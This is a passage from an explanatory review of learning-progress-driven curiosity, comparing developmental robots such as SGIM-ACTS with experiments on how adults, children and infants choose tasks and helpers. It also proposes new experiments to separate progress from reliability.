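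Comparing her average progress after lessons with her average progress after practice estimates this only if she takes lessons and practises in similar circumstances. She probably doesn't, since people tend to ask for help when they are stuck. Suppose that in good spells a lesson produces progress of 0.12 and practice 0.10, and that in bad spells a lesson produces 0.04 and practice nothing. Lessons are better in both, but if 90 of her 100 lessons fall in bad spells and 90 of her 100 practice sessions fall in good ones, lessons average 0.048 and practice 0.09. Keeping separate records for each stroke does not solve this, because good and bad spells can occur within the same stroke.

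Held-out tests would remove some of these errors if the learner took them alone, on goals and at times that do not depend on its choices. They would show whether skills transfer to other strokes, and a coach's help during the lesson would not inflate the score. The self-tests in CURIOUS come close to such tests, and the program in *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* counts only episodes outside its own training plan. Nguyen and Oudeyer tested SGIM-ACTS regularly, but only to compare methods, and the robot did not use the results to choose its teachers.

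The player cannot tell from tests alone whether Tuesday's lesson or Wednesday's practice caused the gain. To find out, she could randomise her requests. Whenever she considers a lesson, she tosses a coin to decide whether to book it or practise instead, so that lessons and practice are equally likely in good and bad spells. She then tests her backhand a week later, which gives the new grip time to work.

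The drawback is the time this takes. If her results vary from week to week by about 0.10 for other reasons, 16 weeks of each kind would give an estimate of the coach's benefit with a standard error of about 0.035. That is precise enough to detect a benefit of 0.10, but it takes 32 weeks for one coach and one stroke.

The random episodes in SGIM-ACTS already include randomised requests, but the robot scores each one at the end of the episode and adds the score to the same average as the rest, rather than treating them as an experiment. Neither the SGIM robots nor CLIC checked some episodes later whether randomly chosen requests had led to better results than randomly chosen practice.

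With a simulated learner, researchers could compare a lesson with practice more directly by saving the learner's memory, having one copy take the lesson and another practise, and testing both after the same amount of training time. Pappalardo and colleagues cite earlier work that ran similar trials with tasks, training on one and measuring the effect on another. They used a language model instead, partly because such trials take a lot of resources. Trials with teachers would also take up the teachers' time.

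## Whether children and adults choose tasks and helpers by learning progress

Robots that follow learning progress tend to move from easy activities to harder ones, much as children do, and their designers have taken this as a reason to think children follow progress too. Experiments on people's choices test the idea more directly, and they give it moderate support for choosing tasks but much less for choosing whom to ask for help.

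### From robots to a claim about infants

In 2007, Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer proposed the "progress-drive hypothesis" about early imitation. They suggested that infants imitate when they are getting better at predicting imitation, so a general drive for progress could explain the behaviour without a special urge to copy people. The robot dog that ended up vocalising at another robot fits this idea.

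Clément Moulin-Frier, Sao Mai Nguyen and Oudeyer applied the idea to speech in 2014. Their program controlled a simulated vocal tract, chose its own target sounds, and favoured those on which its competence was changing fastest. It first learned to produce a voice, then simple sounds without articulation, then something like syllables. When it could also imitate adult sounds, it mostly explored alone at first and imitated later, because copying speech brought little progress until it could control its own voice. Infants go through a broadly similar sequence.

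A simulation of this kind shows that following learning progress is enough to produce the sequence, given this vocal tract and these sounds. Infants might still develop the same sequence another way, as a robot might have done with the stages on the play mat. The body may impose much of the order, since nobody can articulate a syllable without first having a voice. The simulation is more useful for making predictions. If it is right, two infants of the same age should differ in how much they imitate, depending on how well each controls its own voice.

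Moving from easy tasks to hard ones is weak evidence that people choose by learning progress. Baranes, Oudeyer and Jacqueline Gottlieb (2014) let adults choose freely among 64 games of varying difficulty and asked them how much they had improved and expected to improve. People tended to go from easier games to harder ones and preferred new games, but their reports of progress were unrelated to what they chose next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, describe this result and point out that people may be poor judges of their own improvement. Later experimenters therefore calculated progress from what people did.

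### Adults guessing what monsters eat

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 adults played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned the answer. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined which food a monster liked. The second family added a feature that didn't matter, and in the third the food depended on two features together. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

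After 15 required guesses on each family, players had 250 free choices. The researchers told about half the players to learn as much as possible for a test at the end, and told the others to play whatever they liked.

| Monster family | Share of choices, told to prepare for a test | Share of choices, free to play |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 21% | 33% |
| One feature plus a distraction | 19% | 21% |
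| Two features together | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

The players preparing for a test chose the random family most. A learner that followed only progress would have given it up, so something else must also have guided them. Many seem to have chosen the family where they made the most mistakes.

To separate the two influences, Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction $U$ of family $i$ at turn $t$ as

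$$U_{i,t} = w_{PC}\, PC_{i,t} + w_{LP}\, LP_{i,t},$$

where $PC$ is the player's success over the last 15 guesses on that family and $LP$ is the change in success between the earlier and later parts of those 15. They estimated the two weights separately for each player, leaving out 17 people who had not mastered any family. A model with both terms predicted choices better than a model with either one alone for more than 70% of players, even after a penalty for its extra weight. It did so whether or not the players expected a test.

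Progress affected people's choices, but their average preference for it was weak, so the better fit does not mean that most people seek progress. The weight on success averaged −0.23 for players preparing for the test, who leaned towards difficult families, and +0.26 for the others. The weight on progress averaged only 0.06 and 0.08, and varied by about 0.64 from person to person. Many players must therefore have had negative weights on progress, meaning they tended to leave a family when they were improving at it.

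Part of that weakness may come from the measurement. If the 15 guesses are split into seven and eight, a player guessing at random will show a change of roughly 26 percentage points either way by chance. The players' own sense of their improvement may have been steadier than the researchers' estimate.

Ten and colleagues also compared players who chose mainly by progress with players who mainly sought out difficulty. The progress group spent less time on the random family, and 64% of its players mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the difficulty group. The researchers conclude that following progress makes learning more efficient. The causation could also run the other way, since only players who are beginning to understand the hardest learnable family have progress to follow there.

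Two other experiments from 2023 offer similar evidence. Julia Leonard and colleagues found that young children persisted more at a challenge when their performance had been rising than when it had stayed flat. Ceyda Sayalı and colleagues adjusted a task to each adult's ability. People enjoyed the challenging versions more than the easy ones, and their pupil size, a sign of mental effort, tracked changes in their accuracy. That study measured engagement, though, not what people would choose to do next.

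### A hiding game for adults and four-year-olds

Poli and colleagues designed a game in which one of three characters hides behind a long hedge and the player guesses where it will reappear. One character reappeared at positions scattered widely around a spot that seldom moved. Another reappeared close to its spot, but the spot often jumped. The third was in between in both respects. Players could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for correct guesses.

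The researchers used a statistical model of learning to estimate, from moment to moment, the likely error in a player's predictions. They defined progress as the fall in this error from one turn to the next, and novelty as how little a player had seen of a character. They then tested whether progress and novelty predicted when players left a character and which one they went to.

Among 55 adults, an increase of one standard deviation in progress lowered the odds of switching characters by about 12%. Novelty had no clear effect on when players left a character, but it had a larger effect than progress on which one they chose next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 87 children played the same game on a touchscreen for about four minutes on average. The table shows the probability that players chose one of the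 two other characters when it was ahead of the other by one unit on the study's scale, which for the adults is one standard deviation. A probability of 50% would mean no influence.

| Advantage of one character over the other | Adults | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| More novel | 71% | 57% |
| More progress expected | 56% | 59% |

The size of the expected error had no detectable effect on the children's choices, which is evidence against the idea that they simply choose whatever surprises them most often. The result for learning progress is less certain, because its margin of error ranges from almost no effect to a large one.

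Expected progress on a character is the size of the player's latest error minus the error the model predicts for the next guess, so it is high when the last guess was unusually bad. A player who returns to a character because she has just missed it badly would count as seeking progress, even if she had never improved at it. An SGIM robot averages its recent gains, so it would not necessarily make the same choice.

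The children as a group did not get better at the game, though some did. Those who improved tended to stay with a character while they were making progress, as the adults did. Those who did not improve were more likely to leave a character when their progress was higher, and they stuck with familiar characters. Poli and colleagues suggest that some children may prefer situations they feel they control, but they cannot tell whether this preference caused the poor performance or resulted from it.

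The game might also help settle whether people follow signed learning progress or its absolute value. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a signed measure like Poli and colleagues' can lead a learner to explore badly, and they call for new experiments to distinguish the two interpretations. When a character's hiding spot jumps, the player's predictions suddenly get worse. A player who follows signed progress should then tend to leave, while one who follows absolute progress should tend to stay and find out what has changed.

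### Where infants look

*Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (Poli, Serino and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which eight-month-olds, who cannot choose a game, could end a sequence by looking away for more than a second. In each sequence, a shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then in one of four corners. It appeared in one of the corners more often than the others, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time depending on the sequence.

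The researchers calculated how much each appearance should change the beliefs of an ideal learner, a quantity called information gain. If $p$ is the learner's probability for each corner before the event and $q$ is its probability afterwards, the gain is

$$\sum_{\text{corners}} q \log_2 \frac{q}{p}.$$

At the start, each corner has a probability of 25%. If one appearance raises the top left corner to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, the gain is about 0.08 bits. Surprise, by contrast, depends only on how unlikely the event was. If a shape kept appearing in random corners, each appearance would be as surprising as the last, but the learner would gain less and less from it.

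Infants looked longer when there was more information to gain, and tended to look away when there was none left. Information gain predicted their behaviour better than surprise or predictability. De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity in Early Childhood*, found the same link between information gain and looking time. More than half of the infants they started with came from the earlier study, so this was not an independent replication.

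Information gain is closely related to prediction progress, but it measures how much an ideal learner's beliefs change, and a change can make beliefs less accurate. The infants' own predictions did improve, since their eyes reached the favourite corner about 180 milliseconds faster than the other corners.

De Boer and colleagues also tested 60 of the children at three and a half and found that their sensitivity to information gain as infants predicted their IQ. This only weakly supports the idea that curiosity helps children learn more. The linear relationship the researchers had planned to test was absent, and the link appeared only in a more flexible model, mainly among the third of infants who had been most sensitive. Most of the families were also highly educated.

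A simpler account of infants' attention is that they like things of medium difficulty. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) found that infants of seven and eight months were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very unpredictable. Ten and colleagues suggest that such preferences may come from an attraction to progress. However, *The Curious U* (2025) shows that progress predicts a preference for medium difficulty only when learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If the first few attempts bring the largest gains, a learner who follows progress should prefer whatever is newest. A preference for medium difficulty therefore isn't evidence of progress-seeking unless the researcher also knows the shape of the learning curve.

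### Reliable people

A tennis player could choose a coach by his reputation, by her own doubts, or by how much he has improved her game. Experiments on infants have tested the first two criteria.

In *Infants prefer to imitate a reliable person* (2011), Diane Poulin-Dubois and colleagues at Concordia University tested the trust of 60 infants aged 13 to 16 months in an adult they had just met (Counseling Today). The adult looked excitedly into a container, and the infants could then check whether it held a toy. Her excitement was a reliable sign of a toy for one group but not for the other. She then switched on a touch light with her forehead, and 61% of the infants with a reliable adult copied this, compared with 34% of the others (Medical Xpress, 2011).

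The cue here is the adult's reliability, and learning progress explains the result poorly. If the unreliable adult's containers were always empty, her excitement predicted an empty container as accurately as the other adult's predicted a toy. A learner who cared only about improving its predictions would have had no reason to prefer either adult. The infants also applied what they had learned about the adults from the containers to a task with a lamp. In this they behaved more like a learner that keeps one overall score per person than like SGIM-ACTS, which keeps separate records for each kind of goal and would have started afresh with the lamp.

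### People who are expected to explain something

*Infants' preferences for native speakers are associated with an expectation of information* (Begus, Gliga and Southgate, 2016) comes closer to testing learning progress. In the study, 45 infants aged 11 months watched videos of two women with objects. One woman named the objects, while the other only pointed and said "Oooh". In another version, one woman showed what the objects were for and the other just handled them. The researchers then showed each woman with a new object and measured the infants' theta activity, a slow brain rhythm that rises in adults before they receive information they are about to memorise.

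Theta activity was higher when the infants were waiting for the informative woman to act. In a further experiment with 14 infants who had heard only English at home, it was also higher before an English speaker spoke than before a Spanish speaker did. The difference appeared over the sides of the head but not the front.

These infants seem to have expected more information from the person who had supplied it before, which is different from expecting their own skill to improve. The women first demonstrated their habits with familiar objects, whose names and uses the infants may well have known already, so the infants could have learned who explains things without learning anything about the objects. Begus and colleagues mention learning progress as one possible reason for preferring native speakers, whose information may be easier to connect with what the infant knows. But they did not test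 what the infants learned or let them choose between the women.

In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise (2020) report that 12-month-olds actively seek information from knowledgeable adults. Older children can judge whether a teacher's choices will lead to learning. In *Children Understand How Adults’ Achievement Goals Drive Actions* (2026), children heard about a pupil who read at level 5 and two teachers who wanted the pupil to learn. One teacher chose a level 6 book and the other a level 4 book, and 71% of the children thought the teacher with the harder book had done better. When the teachers wanted the pupil to perform well, 76% favoured the easier book. The children were comparing expected progress with expected success, but they were judging for someone else and had been told the reading levels.

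### Asking when unsure

Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, tested whether infants ask for help because they are uncertain. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and 80 infants aged 20 months had to point to the box with the toy after a delay of 3 to 12 seconds. On some trials a curtain concealed the hiding, so the infant could not know where the toy was. The researchers taught half of the infants that they could turn to their parent for help instead of pointing.

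Infants who had been taught to ask for help pointed correctly 66% of the time, compared with 56% for those who hadn't. They gave about as many right answers but fewer wrong ones, so they were using help to avoid mistakes. They asked more often when they hadn't seen the object being hidden, and when they had waited longer. Fourteen of the 40 infants taught to ask never asked, and they performed no better than those who hadn't been taught.

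This result supports uncertainty, and almost rules out learning progress, as the reason the infants asked for help. The parent's answer to one trial didn't make the infant any better at the next. The infants had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and they did not ask more often with experience, as they would have if they had been learning that asking helped. The rules for machines that ask when they are unsure describe these infants better than SGIM-ACTS does.

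Infants also consider why they are failing. When a toy doesn't work, either the child is using it wrongly or the toy is broken. Gweon and Schulz found that 16-month-olds asked for help more often when they themselves were the more likely cause. A progress rule cannot distinguish these causes, just as it cannot distinguish the tennis player's topspin serve from her coach's smash before she has had a lesson in either. Someone who can work out why she failed doesn't need a random lesson to tell the two shots apart.

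### Whether asking leads to learning

If children ask for help where it will improve them most, they should learn more from answers they asked for. In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014) showed 16-month-olds pairs of unfamiliar objects, waited for them to point to one, and then demonstrated how to use either that object or the other. Ten minutes later, the infants were more likely to reproduce the use if they had pointed to the object, although they had watched both kinds of demonstration equally closely. They may have pointed because they expected to learn, or because they liked the object, which could also have made its use easier to remember. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (2025) compared infants who chose which objects to hear named with infants who received a random sequence or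 another child's choices, and found no evidence that choosing helped.

Toddlers have enough opportunities to learn which helpers are useful. In recordings of everyday behaviour, *Growing Communicators* (2026) found that they sought information or help about five times an hour, in roughly 8% of the interactions they started. At that rate, a toddler would take about 120 hours to make the 600 requests that an SGIM-ACTS robot would need for five lessons per strategy and region.

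The cost of help may also affect people differently than it affects the robot in SGIM-ACTS, where it lowers interest in a teacher. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) found that the effort people expected to spend did not change how curious they were. They might still decide that an answer wasn't worth the effort, but they would then be weighing cost separately from curiosity, as a designer does by subtracting cost from learning progress.

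### Separating progress from reliability

None of these experiments varied how much a helper had improved the learner while keeping the helper's accuracy the same, so they leave open whether people return to a helper because that person's earlier help made them better.

The monster game could be adapted to test this. Players could consult one of two advisers before each guess, both of whom are always right. One only names the food, while the other also points out the two features that determine it. Players would score equally well with either adviser, but only the second would improve the guesses they make alone. A player who chooses by reliability would have no preference, and one who chooses by uncertainty would know when to ask but not which adviser to ask. A player who chooses by learning progress would come to prefer the second adviser once she had made enough guesses alone to notice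 the difference.

The explanation also contains more information, so a preference for the second adviser could just be a preference for people who explain things, as in the infants' theta activity. Adding a third adviser would test this. He would explain just as much and as accurately, but only about the family the player has already mastered. Players who value explanation for its own sake should keep consulting him, while those who follow their own progress should stop.
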